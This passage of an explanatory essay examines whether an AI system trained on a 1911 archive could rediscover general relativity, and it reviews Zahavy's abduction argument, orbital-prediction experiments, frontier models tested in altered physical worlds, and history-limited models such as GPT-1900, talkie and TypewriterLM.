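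Testers can't create 50 scientific revolutions to test a system on. They could run it 50 times on general relativity, which would show how reliably it finds that theory, but not whether it could find natural selection or quantum mechanics. They can create as many artificial worlds as they like, but the laws of those worlds are usually much simpler than Einstein's. Doing well on both tests would be more convincing than doing well on only one, because each makes up for the other's weakness.

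A defender of the original test can fairly reply that one case is sometimes enough. General relativity is so intricate that a system is very unlikely to arrive at the correct equations by accident. A single clean pass would therefore be good evidence that the system had the ability on at least one occasion, but weaker evidence of how reliable or broad that ability was.

### Who chooses the question

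A tester who asks for a new theory of gravity has already decided that gravity needs one, and several critics think deciding what needs explaining is the most important part of discovery. 张 gives the example of Newton, who had Kepler's mathematical rules for planetary motion but still had to judge which phenomena needed explaining and what kind of theory could explain them. Max Planck had a formula for the radiation of hot bodies that agreed well with experiment, but he kept asking why it worked and arrived at the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts. 张 thinks AI is getting better at finding patterns but is not yet good at deciding which questions are worth such persistence.

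The essayist in 虎嗅网 adds that people set the goals of current AI systems. A scientist bothered by two theories that do not fit together may pursue the matter without being asked, but on this view such a system would not, even if it noticed the conflict. Wolf wants tests of whether models challenge what they learned in training, take bold counterfactual approaches, make general proposals from tiny hints and ask non-obvious questions. An exam with a set problem measures the last of these least well.

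Scientists may be drawn to a question by something outside the data. The British writer Ian Leslie, building on Zahavy's point that general relativity had very little data behind it, suggests that great scientists often have deep convictions that guide where they search. Kepler's neoplatonism made him want the Sun at the centre. Michael Faraday believed that God had made nature orderly, so he expected apparently separate forces to be connected. Einstein was convinced that the universe is a unified whole.

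Convictions are not that mysterious, though, since a tester could instruct a system to prefer unified explanations. They are also unreliable guides, and hindsight makes them look better than they were. Einstein's belief in unity led him to spend roughly his last three decades on a theory combining gravity and electromagnetism, without success. A system would need the judgement to follow a conviction where it is productive and drop it where it isn't, a judgement Einstein himself did not always have.

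The question behind general relativity was already public by 1911, since Poincaré and Minkowski had tried to reconcile gravity with special relativity. Asking a system to do the same therefore gives it no more than Einstein's competitors had. Einstein also asked a more unusual question, how to extend relativity to accelerated motion, but he had raised it in his 1907 article, which any 1911 archive contains. So the objection is weaker for general relativity than for a discovery whose central question nobody had yet asked.

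A more open prompt, such as one that names only the field of physics, would also test the choice of question, so a pass would prove more. But a failure would prove less, because a system could fail unfairly. By the end of 1911, the literature included Ernest Rutherford's evidence that atoms have a tiny nucleus, Planck's quantum, and a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits. Niels Bohr combined them in 1913 into a new theory of the atom. A system that did the same would have made one of the great discoveries of the century, yet it would fail a test that accepts only general relativity.

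### Recombination and creation

Einstein built general relativity largely from mathematics that others had already developed. A system that put the same parts together might be recombining old ideas, which critics often say is all that AI does. The essayist in 虎嗅网 explains the difference with the term "paradigm", which the historian of science Thomas Kuhn made famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A paradigm is the set of concepts, methods and standards that the scientists of a period share. Most research solves problems within the paradigm, but when enough results do not fit, scientists may replace it.

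On this account, a system trained on the old literature would learn the old standards along with the facts. It might see the contradiction between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light, and even generate the right hypothesis among many others. But it would reject that hypothesis as unreasonable because every text it had read assumed that time is absolute.

Such a system might instead try to preserve the existing theory, as many physicists did with the ether. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes Michelson and Morley's 1887 apparatus, which split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them. Tiny differences in travel time were supposed to reveal the Earth's motion through the ether. When no such difference appeared, many physicists, including Michelson, assumed that something was hiding the ether's effects.

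Lorentz repaired the old theory by proposing that moving bodies contract, whereas Einstein removed one of its assumptions. This distinction is more useful than the one between recombination and creation, because excluding recombined ideas would disqualify general relativity, in which Einstein joined the equivalence principle to a geometry that was half a century old. A grader could look at which old assumptions the system had given up, as Einstein gave up absolute time in special relativity and a fixed, flat spacetime in general relativity.

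The same difficulty arises in judging AI's recent work. 张 reports that an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, and that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance. The system had introduced some small new abstractions and had not simply searched by brute force. But Mullainathan distinguished the result from Einstein's kind of leap, because the proof combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. If new abstractions can appear in work that is largely recombination, the difference between inventing ideas and recombining them is one of degree.

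The closer a theory was to the ideas of its time, the less a system has to contribute to find it, and the weaker a pass is as evidence of a rare ability. This is a reason to prefer general relativity to special relativity as the target. A pass on general relativity would still be some evidence of that ability, since nobody had suggested by 1911 that gravity might be a metric.

### How far a result should change anyone's mind

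Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how these objections affect the result. The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. Suppose that before the test, an observer gives a system a probability of 0.2 of being an AGI. An AGI would have a 0.3 chance of passing, and any other system a 0.01 chance. The probability that a system that passes is an AGI is then

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.06 / 0.068 ≈ 0.88

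If 200 of 1,000 such systems are AGIs, then on average 60 of the AGIs and 8 of the other 800 systems pass. So 60 of the 68 systems that pass are AGIs, as are 140 of the 932 that fail. A failure therefore lowers the probability that a system is an AGI only from 0.2 to about 0.15.

In this example, a failure is much weaker evidence than a pass because even an AGI rarely passes. An observer who expected almost any system to fail learns little from a failure. A pass is strong evidence because it is 30 times as likely from an AGI as from anything else, but that ratio holds only if narrow systems hardly ever pass. If they pass more often, a pass quickly becomes weaker evidence.

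| Chance that a system that is not an AGI passes | Probability of AGI after a pass | Probability of AGI after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

If other systems pass the test as often as AGIs do, a pass is not evidence of AGI. If specialised systems pass more often than general ones, a pass is evidence against AGI. That could happen if developers knew the target in advance and built systems specifically to reach it.

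A pass can be excellent evidence of scientific ability even when it is poor evidence of AGI. Suppose that 200 of the 800 other systems are physics specialists with the same 0.3 chance of passing as an AGI, while the remaining 600 have a 0.01 chance. On average, 60 AGIs, 60 specialists and 6 others pass. A system that passes then has a 95% chance of being one of the 120 with real ability in physics, but only a 48% chance of being an AGI. This is close to the modest conclusion in 虎嗅网 that a pass would show something like a top scientist's creativity.

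More physics tests would not fix this. If the specialists are as good as the AGIs at every discovery in physics, the probability of AGI can never rise above 50%, however many discoveries a system reproduces. A discovery in another field, such as natural selection, helps much more. Suppose the physics specialists have only a 0.01 chance of making that discovery and the AGIs again have 0.3. If, within each group, passing one test does not change the chance of passing the other, a system that passes both has about a 96% chance of being an AGI. It would still have shown only that it could do science, and the figure is that high because the example includes no system that is good at all science and bad at everything else.

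How much a failure proves depends mainly on what AGI means. The example gives an AGI a 0.3 chance of passing, which allows for bad luck and for a system that stops at a flawed theory like Einstein's *Entwurf*. Someone who takes Hassabis's definition in its strongest sense, and gives the system plenty of time and data, might put that chance at 0.9. A failure would then lower the probability that the system is an AGI from 0.2 to about 0.02. Someone who takes AGI to mean median human ability might give an AGI the same 0.01 chance of passing as any other system, and then neither a pass nor a failure would change the probability that the system is an AGI.

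## The argument that language models cannot invent new physical principles

In *LLMs can't jump*, dated 27 January 2026, Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy uses the history of general relativity to argue that today's language models could not have invented the theory, even with everything Einstein knew. The reason, he says, is that they lack a form of reasoning called abduction. If he is right, training the same kind of model on more text would not be enough.

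### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted inferences by how they connect a rule, a case and a result, using a bag of white beans as his example.

Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in a bag are white, and a handful came from the bag, the handful is white. Induction infers a rule from observed cases. Someone who draws many handfuls from the bag and finds only white beans concludes that all the beans in it are white. Abduction infers an explanation for a result. Someone who finds white beans on a table, beside a bag known to hold only white beans, infers that the beans on the table came from the bag.

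Deduction guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true. Induction can fail because the next handful may contain a black bean, and abduction can fail because the beans on the table may have come from the kitchen.

Astronomers have used abduction to infer new cases under a known rule and to infer new rules. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by assuming that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He kept Newton's law and inferred a new case. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new rule. Zahavy's definition of abduction covers both kinds of explanation, but his argument is about new rules.

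### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy begins with a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. It shows discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps from sense experience to axioms (the basic assumptions of a theory), deduces consequences from them, and compares those consequences with experience. Zahavy asks what kind of reasoning could make the jump.

Zahavy rules out induction because there was too little data. He is arguing against a theory by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who describes discovery as compression, the search for a short program that reproduces the observations. Most AI systems learn by reducing the error in their predictions, and the predictions of Newton's theory had almost no error. Zahavy thinks such a system would have had nothing to push it towards a new theory of space and time. It might have added a planet to explain Mercury's orbit, as astronomers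 did.

He rules out deduction as a source of new physical principles because a deduction has to start from axioms. He concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and that it might even find Einstein's mistake about static gravitational fields by dropping different assumptions in turn.

The remaining form of inference is abduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can perform ordinary abduction, as when a doctor matches symptoms to a known disease. He denies that they can perform what the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani calls manipulative abduction, or "thinking through doing", which Zahavy uses to mean inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

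Zahavy's example is Einstein's realisation in 1907 that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight, which led him to the equivalence principle. Zahavy presents the accelerating laboratory as a closed lift with a physicist inside. In his reading, Einstein imagined how the acceleration would feel, found that it would feel exactly like gravity, and inferred that it was gravity. A language model has been trained on descriptions of falling but has never felt or simulated it. Zahavy concludes that such models are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

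Zahavy proposes a world model as the remedy, meaning an AI system that learns to simulate an environment. He does not think a video generator such as Google's Veo is enough, since it shows an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training videos. Google DeepMind's Genie lets a user or another program act inside the simulated scene, and a more physically consistent successor might let an AI system cut the lift's cable and see what happens. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences, since a mathematician's jump may start from something other than physical experience.

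When the paper attracted attention on X, he wrote there that it was his personal position and did not mean that language models could never make scientific discoveries. He stood by the position but added that he might be wrong and that scaling up current systems might lead to new inventions in physics.

### How much the data could have shown

Newton's theory makes only a tiny error in predicting Mercury's orbit. The planet travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, and the theory leaves 43 arcseconds of its perihelion's advance unexplained, which is 8 parts in 100 million of the distance travelled. A program that minimised its average error over all the planets would gain very little by correcting it.

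However, astronomers compare an error with the precision of their measurements. Einstein's figure for the anomaly was nine times its stated uncertainty. A program that weighted errors this way would have a clear signal that something was wrong. Einstein had noticed the anomaly by December 1907, when he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a relativistic theory of gravity would explain Mercury's motion. Zahavy is still right that the anomaly could not have led anyone to curved spacetime by itself, because a hidden planet or a small change to Newton's formula would have explained it more simply.

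The observation that mattered most to Einstein, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, was consistent with Newton's theory, but the theory did not explain it. A program that rewards short theories would have some reason to look for one with a single kind of mass. Zahavy anticipates this reply and answers that general relativity looks simple only in hindsight, and that Einstein had to pass through more complicated theories to reach it. This is a serious difficulty for a program that accepts only immediate improvements, but many search methods keep worse candidates for a while in case they lead to better ones. A program that used such a method would still have to judge which candidates were worth keeping.

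The argument about prediction error also applies better to a program trained on planetary positions than to a language model, which trains on text. By 1911 physicists had written about the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity, so a model could learn of the problem by reading. Zahavy thinks a model could find contradictions in the scientific literature, much as a program can flag faulty code, but he doubts that it could choose the right axioms to resolve those contradictions.

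### Finding axioms without deducing them

A system could guess a theory's axioms and discard the guesses whose consequences fail, even though nobody can deduce the axioms from within the theory. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) propose software that would adopt provisional axioms, use algebra programs to work out what follows, and treat contradictions as the error to reduce. The contradictions would supply the error signal that is missing in Zahavy's account. They have not built the software, and the number of possible axioms is enormous.

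Zahavy's concession about deduction is narrower than it may seem. The assumptions he lists from Einstein's work of 1912 and 1913 include the equivalence principle, motion along geodesics in curved spacetime, and a field equation containing a curvature tensor. This list already includes the idea that gravity is geometry, so a model given it would only have to do the work Einstein did from 1913 to 1915.

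Zahavy also makes the remaining work look more mechanical than it was by attributing the delay to one "fatal error" about static fields. Janssen and Renn found that Einstein's ideas about coordinates also held him back. A system would have to question a conviction about what the coordinates meant, as well as correct a calculation.

The date of the jump matters even more for Hassabis's test, because Zahavy places it in 1907 and a 1911 archive already includes the equivalence principle. A language model taking the test would therefore not have to make the jump that Zahavy says it cannot. His argument predicts failure only if representing gravity by a metric, in 1912, required another jump of the same kind. He does not argue that it did, and he treats that period as one of consolidation. An archive that ended before Einstein's 1907 article would test his claim more directly.

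### Whether the jump needs physical experience

More of the equivalence principle had already been put into words than Zahavy suggests. Newton stated part of it in the *Principia* of 1687, where he noted that bodies that all undergo the same acceleration in the same direction move relative to one another as if they were not accelerating. Einstein's new step was to extend this from the motion of bodies to all physical processes, including light.

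No bodily sensation could have told him that. Suppose the lift is 3 metres wide and accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, the rate at which a stone falls on Earth. Light crosses it in a hundred-millionth of a second, and in that time the beam appears to drop by

½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

which is less than the width of a proton. Einstein could picture the bending once he had assumed the principle, but he could not have felt or seen it. A world model trained on ordinary video would not contain the effect either. It might help a system notice that falling objects behave alike in the two situations, and the system would still have to propose that light does too.

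Readers who debated the paper online raised the related objection that physical intuition often misleads people about motion, and that Aristotle had as much bodily experience of falling as Einstein did. They thought Einstein's education in physics explained more than his sensations did. Some also complained that Zahavy's history of special relativity is too simple, because he traces the theory to Michelson and Morley's experiment, which Einstein's 1905 paper does not cite. That criticism is fair, but it does not affect his argument about gravity.

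Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. This is good evidence that Einstein used mental images, although people do not always describe their own thought processes accurately. It does not show that images are the only way to reach the idea. Zahavy offers a case study of one discovery by one person, but to support the phrase "structurally incapable", he would need a proof about what language models can compute, or experiments in which they fail however they are trained.

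The claim also applies to fewer systems than its wording suggests. Many AI models now train on images, sound and video as well as text, and AI agents can write and run physics simulations. A system that simulates a falling lift and changes the conditions meets at least part of Zahavy's requirement. Hassabis's version of the test allows any AI system, so another kind of system might pass even if pure language models failed.

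### A model that predicted orbits but not gravity

Zahavy cites one experiment as evidence that AI systems tend to learn shortcuts instead of physical laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated planets and tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. 张 dates the study to July 2026, but it came out in July 2025.

The researchers generated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen, scoring above 0.9999 on R², the usual measure of fit, where 1 is perfect.

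Next they trained the same model a little further to predict gravitational force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, applied it to five samples of other systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that described its predictions in each sample.

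The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The regression produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not contain the distance. When the researchers gave a simpler program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time. The errors therefore came from what the transformer had learned, not from the regression.

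Vafa and colleagues also trained copies of the model on 100 small data sets, each based on a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for situations in which these quantities are similar. This model often did not, and it also often gave similar answers for very different situations. The researchers concluded that it relied on rules of thumb for particular tasks.

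The five formulas are the researchers' descriptions of the model's force predictions. They did not ask the model to discover a law, and it never wrote one down. The model also had abundant data, whereas Zahavy's argument is about discovery when data is scarce. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction does not require the right theory, as Kepler's ellipses had already shown, but it is weaker evidence about whether a system could invent a theory if asked to.

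Lead author Keyon Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team asked only whether AI has moved from prediction to understanding "so far", not whether it ever could. The orbital model's small size is another reason for caution. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* estimates that the largest language models have one to two trillion parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the orbital model, but it notes that the researchers also tested well-known language models.

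### Getting a transformer to learn forces

A later experiment shows that the failure was not inherent in transformers. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of it to how the original model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and before training, the model had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. It needed to know the distance between two bodies to work out the force between them, but its internal map of space was still rough after training on 20 billion of these bin numbers.

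Liu and colleagues gave their transformer continuous coordinates instead. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes. Its predictions improved, but it still did not calculate forces precisely. Given 100 past positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done.

The last change was to let the model see only the two latest positions. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

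r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration due to gravity. The two known positions show how the planet is moving, and the model has to supply the acceleration. It cannot fit an ellipse to two points, so it has to calculate something equivalent to the force.

The researchers could read the force from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 when the network saw 100 positions. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse more accurately from the network that saw 100 positions. That network, which fitted ellipses, also made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. A developer who judged the two by accuracy alone would therefore have kept the Keplerian model and discarded the Newtonian one.

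Liu and colleagues thus undermine the claim that this type of network cannot represent a force, but they do not show that it can discover one unaided. They restricted the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they found the force inside it because they knew what to look for. Their solar systems were also simpler, since every star had the same mass, whereas the stars in the earlier study varied. Two positions alone are not enough to determine a star's mass. Someone preparing a system for the Einstein test would not be allowed to use knowledge of general relativity to choose such a restriction.

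### Frontier models in altered worlds

The orbital models were small and specialised. Dong Zhang's *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) examined three leading general models of the time (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Because all three had been trained on modern physics, Zhang asked them to explain worlds in which it is false.

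In the easiest world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces F = ma. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and each substance moves towards its natural place. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum and the temperature of a sealed cup.

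The models had to work out the rules from 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, such as a block that reaches its full speed the instant someone pulls it. They first had to propose a small set of rules to explain all the observations. They then rewrote the rules precisely, predicted the outcomes of new situations, and checked their own work for mistakes, each in a new session. Zhang banned words such as "mass", "acceleration" and "energy" so that the models could not simply repeat a textbook. Two language models graded the answers, and a person settled their disagreements. Each model attempted each world five times.

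| World | Attempts that found acceptable rules | Attempts that passed overall | Faulty attempts in which the model reported no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 5 of 6 |
| Aristotle's physics | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 7 of 9 |
| Decay World | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

The overall pass rates understate how well the models found the rules. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right all five times but failed three times because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. One Claude attempt at Aristotle's physics lost marks partly because it promised not to import the modern answer about a falling feather, when the instructions forbade mentioning it. The test measures obedience to unusual instructions as well as reasoning about physics. Gemini's failures were more basic, as it usually reverted to Newton's physics in worlds where the observations contradicted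 it.

The most informative errors came from Decay World. In 60 numerical predictions, the models got the amount of a change wrong 23 times but never its direction. They usually went wrong by assuming that energy was the quantity that decayed and calculating everything else from it. For example, a spring that starts with a swing of 10 centimetres and loses 1% of that swing per second should be down to 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 centimetres, after 100 seconds. If its energy lost 1% per second instead, the swing would still be about 6 centimetres, because a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing. One of the observations gave the 3.7-centimetre figure, so a model could have noticed that the assumption was wrong.

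Zhang calls the first stage induction, but it is close to what Zahavy calls abduction. Zahavy describes puzzles with two to five examples as abductive because the examples are too few for statistics, and a dozen unexplained observations are not many more. By that standard, the models often made an ordinary abductive leap. They did not leap to an idea that had never been put into words, since F = mv resembles Aristotle's physics, which any history of science covers. Each model also made only five attempts in each world, which is too few to rank the models reliably.

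A system trained only on old text would face the same pull towards familiar physics, which in its case would be Newton's. The results suggest that it might state a new principle correctly, calculate with the old one, and fail to detect the mistake. In at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained a mistake, the model's review of its own work listed no mistakes. This matters because Einstein's progress after 1913 depended on finding his mistakes.

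### From principles to prediction

Shalyt and colleagues, physicists and AI researchers at the Technion in Israel and at MIT, think the wider field is moving away from the kind of theory Einstein built. In their account, people first predicted patterns, as Maya astronomers did with eclipses. Later they found laws that fitted the data, such as Kepler's, and then principles from which they could derive laws, as in relativity. AI's best-known contributions have moved in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON and Eureqa searched for explicit equations, while recent successes such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast predict accurately without providing a theory that people can read.

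The researchers give practical reasons for this. An accurate forecast is immediately useful, even if nobody understands it. AI developers have also learned that general methods with large amounts of data and computing power often beat methods based on human theories, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton called "the bitter lesson". But this lesson is less helpful for finding new fundamental theories, which tend to begin where data is scarce or where people have misinterpreted it.

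The researchers sort discoveries into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They find AI examples of the first two but none of the third. This absence is only moderately strong evidence that language models cannot invent new principles, because people make very few such discoveries in a century and capable AI systems are only a few years old. The trend they describe also has exceptions among their own examples. For example, in 2026 language models helped physicists find explicit formulas for scattering amplitudes, which give the probabilities of different outcomes when particles collide. The researchers acknowledge that the reversal is a rough pattern in the most visible work, not a law.

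Shalyt and colleagues agree with Zahavy that abduction is central, but they disagree about what AI lacks. They see no fundamental limit on its creativity and cite its recent mathematical results as evidence. In their view, a large enough search easily produces new ideas, and the hard part is estimating which ones are worth years of work. Great physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little text to learn it from. On this account, a language model might well propose the equivalence principle among thousands of other ideas and then fail to pursue it, whereas Zahavy's account implies that the model should not propose it at all. Someone running a test with an earlier cutoff could distinguish between these accounts by reading the model's rejected ideas as well as its final answer.

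The researchers also argue that training teaches language models to produce what most experts would find plausible, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first. This applies more to the later stages of training, when developers reward answers that people approve of, than to learning to predict text. A model that predicts text well has to give some probability to unusual continuations too. The researchers therefore want systems that can hold an unpopular position for a long time while gathering evidence. Such persistence is risky, because Einstein was just as persistent in defending his *Entwurf* theory, which was wrong.

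Other remedies would change what developers reward. According to 张, Mullainathan, who co-wrote the orbital study, wants researchers to judge AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much those theories explain, as well as by accuracy. Shalyt and colleagues also want systems to look for simpler theories, but warn that some subjects may not have one. Protein folding may be too complicated for a short formula, in which case a program like AlphaFold may be the best anyone can do.

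The same doubt applies to fundamental physics, where people have not produced a theory as successful as general relativity for decades either. Shalyt and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations with artificial worlds and with Hassabis's 1911 test, because the testers know that a simple theory exists in both cases. If AI systems found those theories but made no comparable advance in present-day physics, the remaining laws might be too complicated to find or impossible to test with any feasible experiment.

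## Experiments with models trained only on old text

Since 2025 several groups have trained language models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. These history-limited models are the closest anyone has come to the experiment Hassabis described. Only one developer asked a model to come up with relativity and quantum mechanics, and it mostly failed. But all the models are small, and later knowledge easily gets into old text, so both failures and successes are hard to interpret.

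### Why an existing model will not do

Telling a present-day model to reason as if the year were 1911 would be far cheaper than training one only on old text, but *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge that bears on the question only indirectly. A model could avoid mentioning general relativity and still favour a geometric approach because its training text included the fact that geometry worked.

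Disguising the question does not work for relativity either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters was given pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the physics. With the real names in place, it was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the testers renamed every quantity, its accuracy fell to 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But it still got relativity right in all 12 trials, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable even when the variable is renamed.

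### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The project is called Machina Mirabilis and the model is called GPT-1900. It has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words and word fragments). General relativity is harder to reach with this cutoff than in Hassabis's version of the test, because the model would have to find special relativity first.

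In the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla acknowledges that the standard version's 22 billion training tokens include some text from after the 1900 cutoff. He therefore trained a stricter version on earlier text alone, then gave it five passes through a collection of physics texts he had screened for anachronisms.

Further stages taught the model to answer questions and then to reason about physics. Hla used reinforcement learning to train the version he describes in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. The model received evidence about the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies or radioactive decay, and had to work out why nineteenth-century physics could not explain it. This version's score on Hla's physics evaluation peaked at 0.58 during training, and a later version did better.

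Philip Ball wrote about these experiments in *Nature* in September 2026. According to 张, who summarised Ball's feature in Chinese, GPT-1900 failed most of the time. It produced plausible physical language without understanding how the phenomena were connected, and often it only imitated the wording of old texts. Its best answer was about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses.

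That is close to Einstein's idea of 1905, but it leaves out the part that made the idea useful. Einstein proposed that each quantum of light carries an energy hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is Planck's constant. If an electron needs an energy W to escape from the metal, it leaves with at most

E = hν − W

Freeing an electron from potassium takes about 2.3 electronvolts of energy (W). A quantum of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts, so it can free an electron with about 0.8 left over. A quantum of red light carries only about 1.8, so red light frees none, however bright the lamp. The idea that light comes in separate pulses might explain how faint light can eject an electron, but explaining why colour matters also requires the link between energy and frequency.

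The model may not have invented the pulses, either. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books on optics discussed his theory at length, usually to reject it. A grader who knows about light quanta is likely to read them into a vague answer that a physicist of 1900 would have taken for a return to Newton's theory.

Hla's prompts also gave the model a lot of help. Asking why the old physics fails reveals that it does. For general relativity, Hla supplied the thought experiment with the lift. Zahavy regards imagining that situation as the jump language models cannot make, so a model that is given the situation only has to draw the conclusion.

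Hla has also trained a related model, *GPT-1905*, on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from before 1905. Its training data includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. This makes it better suited than GPT-1900 to the version of the test that targets special relativity, which Hassabis described with a 1901 cutoff.

### talkie-1930

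*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, released in April 2026, with 13 billion parameters. Its training data is 260 billion tokens of text from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, all meant to date from before 1931. The researchers chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

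A model with a 1930 cutoff cannot take Hassabis's test, because general relativity was published in 1915. Levine and colleagues cite his question as an inspiration. They suggest later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on the Turing machine and Chester Carlson's 1942 photocopying patent, but the experiments they report are simpler.

In one, they measured how surprising later events were to the model. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated the probability P that the model gave to each text. The measure is

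surprise = −log₂ P / (length of the text in bytes)

If the model gives a 100-letter English sentence, which takes up 100 bytes, a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the sentence scores 1.2 bits per byte. A less probable sentence of the same length scores higher. The average score rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The researchers hope to use such curves to learn how well models can predict the future, but a low score for an event doesn't show that the model could have predicted it unprompted.

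The other experiment is more like the Einstein test, because it required something absent from the training text. The researchers showed models with the same cutoff a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, which grew slowly with model size. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but it is very far from a new theory.

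Levine and colleagues built a program to keep later text out. It scores each document by the short runs of words in it and rejects those that look too modern, but it missed some. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed some of his laws. It dated two 1933 laws to 1935, so the leaked information was patchy. The model also had some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 adds that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly.

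### Models that stop in 1913

Two projects have a cutoff much nearer to Hassabis's. Economic historians at the universities of Zurich and Cologne released Ranke-4B in 2025, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *History LLMs*, by some of the same researchers (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth), describes a workshop in Zurich on such models, which interest historians because they can question them to learn about the past. The other project is TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained on 54 billion tokens of English text and describe in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

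Moving the training cutoff by two years makes a large difference. Einstein and Grossmann published their *Entwurf* theory in 1913, so a complete archive ending that year includes the metric, the major conceptual step of 1912. A model trained on that archive would only have to correct the field equations.

Even so, TypewriterLM probably lacks the *Entwurf* theory, because its archive is in English and the theory appeared in German. An English-only archive would be a serious problem for the Einstein test itself, because much of what Einstein used was not available in English in 1911. His papers of 1907 and 1911 are in German, as is Christoffel's work on curvature, and Ricci and Levi-Civita wrote their account of tensors in French. One exception is Riemann's lecture on geometry, which was translated into English in 1873.

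Hla's models and talkie are also trained wholly or mainly on English text. Cutting any of these archives off at 1911 would therefore make the test much harder than the one Hassabis described, and the archive might not include the equivalence principle. Testers could add the foreign-language papers, since a model can learn several languages. They should not use modern translations, which might introduce modern terms that hint at which ideas mattered.

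### How later knowledge gets in

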